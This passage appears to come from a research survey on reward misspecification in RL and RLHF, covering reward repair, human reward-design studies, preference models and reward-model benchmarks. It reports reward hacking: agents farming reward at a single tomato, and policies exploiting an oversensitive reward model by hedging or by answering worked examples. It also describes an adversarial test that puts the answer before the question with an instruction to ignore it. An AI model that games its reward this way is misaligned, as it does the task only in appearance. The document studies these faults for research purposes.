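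$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \,\text{mean}_{\text{right}}\bigl[g(\tau_w)^2 + g(\tau_l)^2\bigr] + \lambda_2 \,\text{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\bigl[g(\tau_w)^2\bigr],$$

where the first mean covers the pairs that the hand-written reward ranks correctly and the second covers those it gets wrong. The first penalty discourages changes where the formula already works. The second discourages raising the score of the preferred trajectory, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the other one.

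Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 to an exploit, 3 to the reference behaviour and 8 to a good behaviour that nobody has tried, and people prefer the reference to the exploit. Raising the reference to 11 would satisfy that preference, but the next policy would copy the reference. Lowering the exploit to 2 would also satisfy it, and the next policy would then try the good behaviour. The method can still stop before it finds the best behaviour available. If the behaviour worth 8 is better than the reference, the formula already ranks that pair correctly, so the correction does not change even when a better behaviour exists.

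Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with simulated judges who followed the Bradley–Terry model.

| Task | What the true reward measures | Flaw in the hand-written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Health, economic and political costs | Leaves out political cost | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | The patient's health risk | Puts the cost of treatment first | 1,521 |
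| Motorway merging | Mainly commute time | Uses average speed | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes watered | Also pays for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards trained substantially better policies than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, motorway merging, learning a reward from scratch did equally well. The final policies beat the reference policy in all four tasks, and the method worked about as well when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. The method did depend on a reasonable starting formula. When the researchers replaced the formula for the tomato task with a random network, the repair no longer reached near-optimal performance. Doubling the noise in the judges' choices also worsened the results in that task.

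In the tomato task, the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. A reward model learned from scratch on 1,800 comparisons, in which the trajectory that visited more tomatoes was always preferred, rewarded every visit. The agent therefore stayed at one tomato and collected the reward repeatedly. The repaired reward did not have this fault. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues connect the fault to the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues describe.

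A repaired reward can still fail under further optimisation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them for longer than during the repair. In the lockdown and motorway tasks, performance stayed the same or improved. In insulin dosing, the new policies at first came close to the best possible result but got worse with substantially more training. The comparisons had corrected the behaviour that policies reached within the original training time, and longer training apparently led to behaviour that none of the comparisons covered. The researchers advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This precaution is workable, but it means that the repaired reward is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation, and nobody could identify that point without the true reward.

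What counts as a decline also depends on the owner's aim. Pan and colleagues had used the same insulin task with the two rewards swapped. Their hand-written reward was the patient's health risk, and their true reward was the expected cost, as seen by a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment.

### What small simulations can establish

When the true reward is known, researchers can show that a reward model caused a failure and often trace the cause to a particular input. They can then remove that input and retrain the robot. But they can't tell from these tasks how common such failures are. Tien and colleagues chose their main tasks because the problem occurred in them, and many of their figures are averages of three runs.

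The tasks are also simple in ways that could affect the results. The Reacher model takes 13 numbers as input, and the true reward in HalfCheetah is almost a linear function of its inputs. McKinney and colleagues warn that remedies such as averaging several networks may not work at a larger scale. All of these experiments also used simulated judges, whose errors were random or followed a simple rule, whereas people may all make the same mistake for the same reason.

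Even for a single task, the quality of the learned reward depends on how the researchers made their data. In HalfCheetah, Tien and colleagues obtained a sound reward from trajectories spread evenly between expert and random behaviour. In a version of the same task, McKinney and colleagues took most of their clips from an agent that already ran well, and the resulting rewards could not train a new agent.

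## Studies of people who design rewards and give preferences

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 22 had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, training an agent and changing the reward if they didn't like the result. Booth and colleagues then studied this practice in a small grid world, first with thousands of automatically generated rewards and then with 30 people. Although these rewards are formulas rather than fitted models, the people who wrote them often judged how promising a situation was, as people also do when they compare clips for a reward model.

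### The Hungry Thirsty task

The Hungry Thirsty grid world has food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The success metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The best policy is therefore to eat until thirst returns, walk to the water, drink and walk back.

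A reward in this task consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true reward is [0, 0, 1, 1].

Booth and colleagues define overfitting by comparing two rewards across training set-ups, where a set-up is a learning algorithm with its settings and environment. Let $M(r)$ be the true return of an agent trained on reward $r$, let $D$ be the full range of set-ups, and let $D_1$ be the few that the designer tried. The reward $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ such that

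$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M(r_1)] > \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M(r_2)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[M(r_1)] < \mathbb{E}_{D}[M(r_2)].$$

In other words, $r_1$ is better where the designer tested it and worse in general.

To see how common this is, they generated 5,196 rewards with values between −1 and 1, leaving out some that obviously favoured endless drinking. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward in each setting and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger over all of training. The table shows how well the rankings from different settings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

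| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Agents trained on the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] were free of hunger for about 6 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 with 0.8. Comparing four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

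These correlations probably exaggerate the problem. Each ranking uses ten runs per reward, and random variation between runs pushes any correlation towards zero. One reward kept agents free of hunger for 46 steps per episode with one algorithm and for almost none with another. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test with 30 new runs, the averages were about 28 and 3. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best under a flawed reward, so some rewards may have failed for that reason rather than because they suited one learning process.

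Staying close to the true reward seems to have helped. The top reward for a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the true reward multiplied by 0.55 and then lowered by 0.05. Neither change affects the best policy, because every episode has the same length. In follow-up tests with 1,000 runs, this reward did at least as well at the other two discount factors as the rewards that had ranked first there, but it clearly lost to another reward at the higher learning rate.

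### Thirty people write a reward

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were PhD students, 5 were master's students and 7 were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the ten best agents. Graphs showed them the true return as well as the return under their own reward.

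Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy under the true reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 people (53%) had written rewards that failed to encode the task. All the available algorithms could learn from the reward [0, 0, 1, 1], but 29 of the 30 people wrote something more complicated than they needed to.

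Many participants also abandoned a better reward for a worse one. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a person as overfitting if, with any of the three, an earlier reward gave at least 4 more hunger-free steps per episode than the final one. By this measure, 15 of 22 people had overfitted. One of them tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 28 hunger-free steps per episode with one algorithm, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 0.2.

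This test is easier to fail than the formal definition suggests. A person fails if any earlier reward beats their final one with any of three algorithms. The test also leaves out the algorithm the person used, so it doesn't show that the final reward was better where the person had tested it. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 people had overfitted. The 53% figure is more reliable because it comes from computing the best policy and doesn't depend on how well an agent learned.

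### Why participant P25's agent never eats

Participant P25 submitted the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], reasoning that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. This ranking is sensible, since an agent that isn't thirsty will soon be able to eat. But Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

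The reason is clearest when the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in P25's version of the grid. The table shows an agent that reaches the food and then eats for ten steps, the average time until thirst returns.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Eat once more as thirst returns | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
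| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 0.09 | 2.65 |

If the agent spends those 29 steps drinking, it stays hungry but not thirsty and earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.7. The trip in the table is also lucky, because the chance of reaching the food before thirst returns is only $0.9^9$, or 39%. If the agent turns back whenever thirst returns early, it earns an average of about −0.08 per step on its trips. Over 200 steps, the agent that never eats earns 60 and the one that keeps trying to eat earns about −17.

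Removing the 0.3 would not solve the problem. Drinking would then earn nothing, but the trips would earn about −0.2 per step because of the long walks back. When the food is only three steps away, the same calculation gives almost equal results for the two policies under P25's reward. A designer who tests only an easy layout could miss the fault.

Booth and colleagues attribute such failures to a mismatch between how people think about rewards and how algorithms use them. In the session recordings, 83% of participants set rewards by grading how good each state was. The algorithm adds up the rewards over a whole episode, so a mediocre state that the agent can occupy forever may be worth more than a good one that it can reach only by giving up some reward. Only 30% of participants mentioned this. If P25's agent had earned the true reward plus only the change in grade between steps, as in potential-based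 shaping, it would have earned nothing for staying at the water.

More participants graded states than wrote invalid rewards, so grading states doesn't always produce an invalid reward. People can also write an invalid reward despite knowing that rewards add up. Participant P23 explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which has this fault when food and water are in opposite corners.

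The study used one grid world, short sessions and mostly student participants. A professional with more time would probably notice that an agent never eats. But the participants also knew the true reward and could have used it directly, advantages that are rare in practice.

Published reward functions have similar faults. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes a check of nine reward functions from papers on self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher return to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway than to one that stays safely parked. In a simplified version, a car earns 1 point for each stretch of road and loses 1 for a crash, so a car that drives four stretches and then crashes gets 3 points, while a parked car gets 0.

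### What a preference expresses

People who compare clips don't have to choose any numbers, but the fitting algorithm still has to assume what their choices mean. The usual assumption is the partial-return model, in which people tend to prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best the agent could have done. If chance plays no part in what happens, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$ is

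$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Bigl(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Bigr),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return the agent can still earn from state $s$. A clip that contains only best moves has a regret of 0. The chance that people prefer $B$ to $A$ is then a logistic function of $\text{regret}(A) - \text{regret}(B)$.

The two models can rank two failures differently. In Knox and colleagues' delivery task, a van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. For any other step, it loses 1 on a white road and 2 on brick. In both of these invented clips, the van hits a sheep on its third step.

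| Clip | Sum of rewards | Best possible return from the start | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash close to the destination, on a white road | −52 | 48 | 100 |
| Crash far from the destination, on brick | −54 | 31 | 85 |

Under the partial-return model, people choose the first clip 88% of the time because it loses less reward. Under the regret model, they almost always choose the second, because the van in the first clip was about to succeed and so lost more potential reward by crashing. If both clips were on white roads, their total rewards would be equal, but people who judge by regret would still prefer the crash farther from the goal. A reward model fitted to those choices would learn to score two crashes with equal true reward differently, even if people made no mistakes in choosing.

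Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by recruiting workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They explained the rewards as amounts of money, let people drive the van themselves, and asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted held-out preferences best, though it left much of what people chose unexplained. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%.

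A second test supports the same conclusion. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. Both models led to near-optimal policies when given enough of the human data, but with small amounts the regret model did so more often.

The experiment provides less evidence about how people judge failures, because Knox and colleagues excluded participants who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which removed some of the oddest judgements. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best move, which is harder in a less familiar task. When luck affects the outcome, people have to ignore it and judge only the decision, so someone who judges by regret would prefer not buying a lottery ticket even to buying one that wins.

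People may also judge an agent against what they think it can do rather than against the best possible behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. Neither the partial-return model nor the regret model includes such beliefs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the partial-return model remains attractive despite its poorer fit because it is simpler to use. With the regret model, the algorithm needs a new estimate of the best possible return each time the learned reward changes.

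### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

When people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, the function it fits approximates the advantage of each move, which is the negative of its regret. Using the exact advantage function as a reward preserves the best policies. Knox and colleagues (2023) explain that the best move in every state has an advantage of 0 and all other moves have negative advantages, so an agent can do no better than make the best move every time.

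Like other rewards fitted to comparisons, the learned scores may be off by a constant, but a small one does no harm. If the van loses 1 point per step on its way to the destination, a step towards it has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2 because the van wastes that step and needs another to undo it.

| Constant in the fitted scores | Step towards | Step away | One step away and one back |
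|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the first two rows, going back and forth lowers the total, so the van drives straight to the destination. In the third row, each detour adds a point, so a van that maximises the total never arrives.

Knox and colleagues confirmed that the scores of the best moves are what matter. They shifted the learned scores so that the best move in every state scored 0. In all 90 small grid worlds, agents that maximised the sum then did as well as agents that chose the highest-scoring move. They don't recommend this correction in practice, because it could change the best policy if people had actually judged by partial return.

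Chat models mostly avoid the problem because developers usually train them to maximise the score of each reply separately, as if the conversation ended there. This is hard to justify under the partial-return model, because a reply affects the rest of the conversation, but it is correct under the regret model, because the advantage of a reply already includes its consequences. This account reinterprets a method that already works, and the human data supporting it come from people watching a van, not from people comparing chat replies. The problem can still arise if a developer adds up learned scores over many turns or actions, as one might when training an agent.

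### How consistent people's judgements are

Both models assume that people have a preference to express. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test this assumption before deciding how to combine people's answers. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had never thought about, then gave different answers when asked again.

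Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for answers that people gave without already having a preference. In one of them, PRISM, people score chatbots' answers. The same person's scores for two nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 such pairs. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone had given exactly the same answer very different scores. They classified 57% of these cases as reflecting no real preference and 32% as reflecting preferences made up on the spot. Since they selected the cases for being inconsistent, the percentages don't measure how common either kind is overall.

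In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistency in 36% of similar pairs, but this figure is too high, because in four of the seven pairs one request was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 and another version 0.

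Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these errors don't cancel out over many people, as random errors largely would, because the more consistent people rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Leaving out the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The scale itself could explain part of this pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will appear consistent whether or not the ratings are thoughtful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent people would produce better reward models.

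Most reward models learn from comparisons, which may be more stable than ratings but are still not very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, people would be this consistent if they had an 80% chance of choosing their usual favourite each time. Even a perfect reward model would then disagree with a fifth of the labels. The sample is small. Slight preferences were especially unstable, so people are probably more reliable when one answer clearly fails. But the error rate could be this high for failures that are hard to tell from successes, and it is close to the 27% in Zhu and colleagues' bandit, where a single unlucky comparison could rank a failure highest.

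Different people agree about as often as the same person does on different days. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found 66% agreement, though for a different task. Using more raters can reduce random error. For spoken answers, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that moderately reliable ratings required three or four raters per item, and that good reliability would cost nine times as much as a single rating.

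Asking people to explain their choices is a less dependable check than it seems. In an experiment for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly replaced the answer a person had chosen with the one the person had rejected, four times for each of 50 people. Of the 50, 39 noticed none of the swaps. Some people justified the answer they had rejected, while others gave reasons that still fitted their first choice. This suggests caution about methods that train a reward model on people's stated reasons, as Hwang and colleagues' does, but it doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary.

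Repeating questions or adding raters will not reveal an error that people make consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a person who takes "helpful" to mean informative when the researchers meant something else. That person may answer the same way every time, and a reward model can learn those answers accurately.

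## Tests of language reward models on answers of known quality

Researchers can avoid relying on unstable preferences by testing a reward model on questions whose right and wrong answers they already know. The model scores a fixed set of answers to each question, and its ranking accuracy is the share of questions on which the right answer scores highest. According to *Discretizing Reward Models*, the best reward models reach 94% on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and 84% on its harder successor, RewardBench 2. These figures give very little information about how the models score wrong answers.

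### What a ranking test leaves out

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished messages from real chatbot users. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The best model tested averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% at picking answers that followed precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

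The table gives invented scores from two reward models for one such prompt.

| Reward model | Right answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Wrong answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −3 | −20 |

Both models get full marks because both score the right answer highest. But a policy that can't yet produce the right answer learns nothing from model A, which scores all its attempts equally, while model B trains it to give wrong answer 1. This is useful if wrong answer 1 is a step towards the right one and harmful if it only sounds better. The benchmark doesn't record which wrong answers are worse, so its results can't show which is the case.

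The sixth domain, called Ties, comes closer to measuring such differences. It has 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score has two parts:

- Accuracy (60%) requires every right answer to score above every wrong one.
- Margin (40%) requires the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong answer to be larger than the spread among the right answers.

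Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers red and green scores of 9 and 6, and the wrong answer brown a score of 5. It passes on accuracy but fails on margin, because green leads brown by only 1 point and trails red by 3. If a policy gives the three answers equally often, the average reward is 6.7. Green scores below that, so training makes it rarer despite being correct. If green scored 8.5, the average would be 7.5, and both correct answers would become more common. Malik and colleagues included the margin so that a reward model has to push a policy towards correct answers more strongly than it pushes the policy to prefer one correct answer over another.

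The margin counts for only a fifteenth of the overall RewardBench 2 score. It also depends on only the highest-scoring wrong answer, so the other wrong answers can have any lower scores without changing it.

### Equal answers with unequal scores

*Discretizing Reward Models* replaces ranking accuracy with two measures. Let $r$ be the learned reward, $u$ the true utility and $\epsilon$ a tolerance below which a difference in score counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two answers scores clearly higher:

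$$D(\epsilon) = P\bigl(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\bigr).$$

Specificity is 1 minus oversensitivity, so it is the probability that two answers of equal quality score within $\epsilon$ of each other. Pairs of equally bad answers count as much as pairs of equally good ones.

The paper illustrates both measures with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", for which it lists six winners and two other players. The table shows how Skywork V1, a popular reward model, scored seven of these names.

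| Name | Title won in 2019 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 |

The answers Sock and Hingis are equally wrong, but Sock scores 3.1 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this implies that people would choose Sock over Hingis 96% of the time. Djokovic and Farah are equally right, but Djokovic scores 18 points higher, which implies odds of about 66 million to 1 that people would choose it over Farah. Farah also scores below Sock, so a policy that answers Farah would earn more reward by switching to the wrong answer Sock.

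With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% on this prompt. It fails on two of the 12 pairs of a right and a wrong name, both involving Farah. The paper gives its specificity as 25%. ArmoRM, which Shang and colleagues used as their true reward, does worse on both measures, at 58.3% and 18.7% with a tolerance suited to its smaller scale.

Even a reward model that never ranks a wrong answer above a right one can be highly oversensitive. Suppose its score is

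$$r(a) = s\,u(a) + d + \eta(a),$$

where $u$ is a whole number, $s$ is the number of points that one level of quality is worth, $d$ is a constant, and $\eta$ is an error always smaller than $s/2$. If one answer is better than another, the difference in quality contributes at least $s$ points to the difference in score. The two errors together can take away less than $s$, so the better answer always scores higher. For two equally good answers, the quality terms cancel and only the errors remain, so the scores almost never match.

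If one level is worth 10 points, failures can score anywhere between −5 and 5, and successes between 5 and 15. Two equally bad answers might then score −4.9 and 4.9, while a success scores 5.1. The ranking is perfect, but the two failures are 9.8 points apart, while the success is only 0.2 points above the higher-scoring failure.

A larger tolerance can hide score differences between equally good answers, but it also hides some real differences in quality. If the errors are spread evenly, the average of discriminative ability and specificity can't exceed 5/6 at any tolerance. Discretisation, which replaces scores below 5 with 0 and scores above 5 with 1, would bring both measures to 100%.

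Discretisation works perfectly here because the errors are bounded and we know where to put the threshold. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, and the average success scores two standard deviations above the average failure. The original scores then rank a success above a failure 92% of the time and below it 8% of the time. Putting a threshold halfway between the averages removes most of these ranking errors, but also turns many correct rankings into ties. A success now ranks above a failure only 71% of the time, ties with it 27% of the time and ranks below it about 2.5% of the time. Two equally good answers get the same score 73% of the time.

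### An audit of four reward models

*Discretizing Reward Models* measured the oversensitivity of four reward models on the Ties prompts. It treated all right answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad, and ignored score differences smaller than a tenth of the spread for that prompt. It then repeated the test after grouping similar scores.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Discriminative ability, grouped scores | Specificity, grouped scores |
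|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

Skywork V1 almost always scored a right answer clearly above a wrong one, but it also gave clearly different scores in more than half of the pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong. Some of these differences may be justified, since one wrong answer can be further from the truth than another. The percentages depend on the tolerance for treating two scores as equal. The researchers chose one that gave the original scores their best results in most settings, so this choice did not exaggerate the problem.

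Their grouping method, called reward clustering, needs no new training. It runs the reward model four times on each answer, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units, and uses the variation between runs to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then uses this estimate to compute the probability that two scores really differ by less than a chosen amount. It puts answers in the same group only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group. Finally, it gives the groups whole-number rewards in order of their average score.

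Grouping substantially lowers performance on the stricter standard that every right answer must score above every wrong one. Skywork V1 met this standard on 99.0% of prompts with its original scores and on 74.5% with grouped scores. For GRM, the figure fell from 83.3% to 35.3%. These drops are much larger than the loss of discriminative ability because a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails the prompt.

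This could happen with the Wimbledon scores. The researchers set the threshold for Skywork V1 to 10 points. The scores for Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis all lie within 6.5 points of one another, so the method would probably group them together. It would then correctly tie the two wrong names with each other, but it would also tie them with two right ones.

Simpler alternatives did not solve the problem. Averaging the four runs hardly changed specificity for three of the models and lowered it for GRM. Splitting the answers to each prompt at the median score raised specificity to about 60% but reduced discriminative ability to about 67%.

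### Pairs of failed answers that differ only in hedging

The researchers deliberately made a reward model oversensitive to test whether a policy would exploit this. The main task was to follow precise instructions, and the irrelevant feature was hedging, meaning more words like "possibly" and "maybe" and fewer like "absolutely". They generated answers with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sorted them into four kinds.

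| | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instructions | A | C |
| Fails to follow them | B | D |

Most of the preference data paired a success with a failure in the same style (A with B, or C with D). The rest paired two successes (A with C) or two failures (B with D), with the hedged answer marked as preferred. These equal-quality pairs made up 10% of the data in one version and 20% in another. A reward model trained on the pairs of failures learns to score one failure above another for a reason unrelated to the task.

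In the 20% version, the policy at first got better at following instructions, but then it hedged more and more and its success rate fell. Early in training, it answered one riddle with a casino, or possibly a nightclub or a bar. By step 112, it was adding "possibly" throughout its answer. Further training also lowered the success rate in the 10% version, but without an obvious collapse. Averaged over three runs, policies trained on clustered scores hedged only a little more and kept their success rate. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well in the 10% version and very badly in the 20% version.

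The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain why a minority of the data can have such a large effect. It generates a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group fail, and the four hedged ones score 0.2 while the four confident ones score 0. After rescaling, the hedged answers get about +1 and the confident ones about −1, the same values that four successes worth 10 and four failures worth 0 would get. On prompts that are still too hard for the policy, a tiny difference between failures can therefore affect training as much as the difference between success and failure does on other prompts. If clustering gives all eight failures the same reward, the group has no effect on the policy.

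The researchers also trained policies on the four real reward models at two strengths of KL penalty, then evaluated them on three tests of maths and instruction-following. Policies trained on clustered scores did better than those trained on the original scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons. In the other 14, they found no significant difference. One of these 14 was a drop on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 51.6% with Skywork V2's original scores to 33.4% with clustered ones. The drop was not significant because it came from one run out of three, in which the policy learned to answer the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question.

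Clustering often helped by reducing how much accuracy the policy lost in training, rather than by teaching it more. With GRM and the weaker KL penalty, training on the original scores reduced accuracy on MATH from 47.2% to 39.5%, while training on clustered scores reduced it only to 45.9%. All of these experiments used one base model. According to the paper, coarser rewards may also slow learning and lower the best performance a policy can reach.

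### Rewording an answer and removing the question

Many features besides hedging can change a score without changing the quality of an answer. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, such as adding typos, paraphrasing, or putting ten quotation marks around each text. Since they usually changed the right and wrong answers in the same way, the right one should still have scored higher. The accuracy of all the leading reward models fell substantially, in some cases below the 50% expected from guessing.

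In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution puts the final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading, so a reward model can tell them apart by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven standard reward models, the one that scored highest on the original benchmark no longer scored highest under 18 of the 28 changes.

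Some changes barely affected accuracy but shifted the scores a lot. Ranking benchmarks don't measure this instability, even though reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves.

Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model on answers and their paraphrases. Let $s$ be the human rating of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\tilde y$ be a paraphrase. The training loss is

$$\bigl(r(x,y) - s\bigr)^2 + \alpha\,\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\bigr)^2.$$

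The second term penalises one form of oversensitivity, a difference in score between two answers with the same meaning. It also helped with changes that the model had not seen in training. One such change put the correct answer before the question, with an instruction to ignore it. This reduced the accuracy of a standard reward model from 85.5% to 28.2%. With $\alpha = 10$, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 65.8%. The penalty somewhat reduced accuracy on unchanged text. On the harder chat questions, it lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 66.4% on the original versions but raised it from 54.1% to 57.7% on the changed ones.

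A reward model can also ignore a difference that matters, scoring a fluent answer to the wrong question as highly as a correct one. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of similar prompts, such as one about what RAM stands for and one about ROM. "Random Access Memory" and "Read-Only Memory" are both well-formed answers, but each is right for only one of the prompts. Reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA chose the right answer 53.6% of the time, and the right prompt for a given answer 49.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored about 82%. These results come from small early models, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

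Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found a similar weakness in newer reward models trained to judge maths solutions. They used the models to select solutions by best-of-$n$ sampling and measured how often the selected solution was correct. They then repeated this with the problem removed from the reward model's input, and again with a different problem in its place. The table shows the average percentage correct on four maths tests.

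| Reward model | No selection | Real problem | Problem removed | Different problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, 8B, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Selection kept most of its benefit when the reward models scored solutions without being given the problem. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly measure whether a solution is coherent, rather than whether it answers the question.

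Selecting solutions without the problem can work even if the reward model would reject a solution to a different problem, because all the candidates attempted the same problem and a worked solution usually repeats enough of it for a reader to check the solution. The reward models also used the problem when they had it. Replacing the problem with another removed the whole benefit for the Llama model, and changing the problem's numbers altered the scores even more than replacing it did. The results do show that coherence alone can earn a high score, and a policy that can't solve a problem can still learn to write a coherent solution.

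Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favoured text written by the language model they were built from, or by closely related models. Two equally poor answers can therefore get different scores depending on which model wrote them.

### When the policy writes new answers

Unlike the fixed answers in a benchmark, a policy's answers change throughout training. To see how much this matters, Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from an untrained policy. The results correlated closely with RewardBench 2 scores (0.87). They then trained policies with 17 of the reward models. The table shows four of these, with results averaged over standard language-model tests. The policies started at 54.1 on the tests in the last column, which differ slightly from those used for best-of-16.

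| Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B, less suitable training settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

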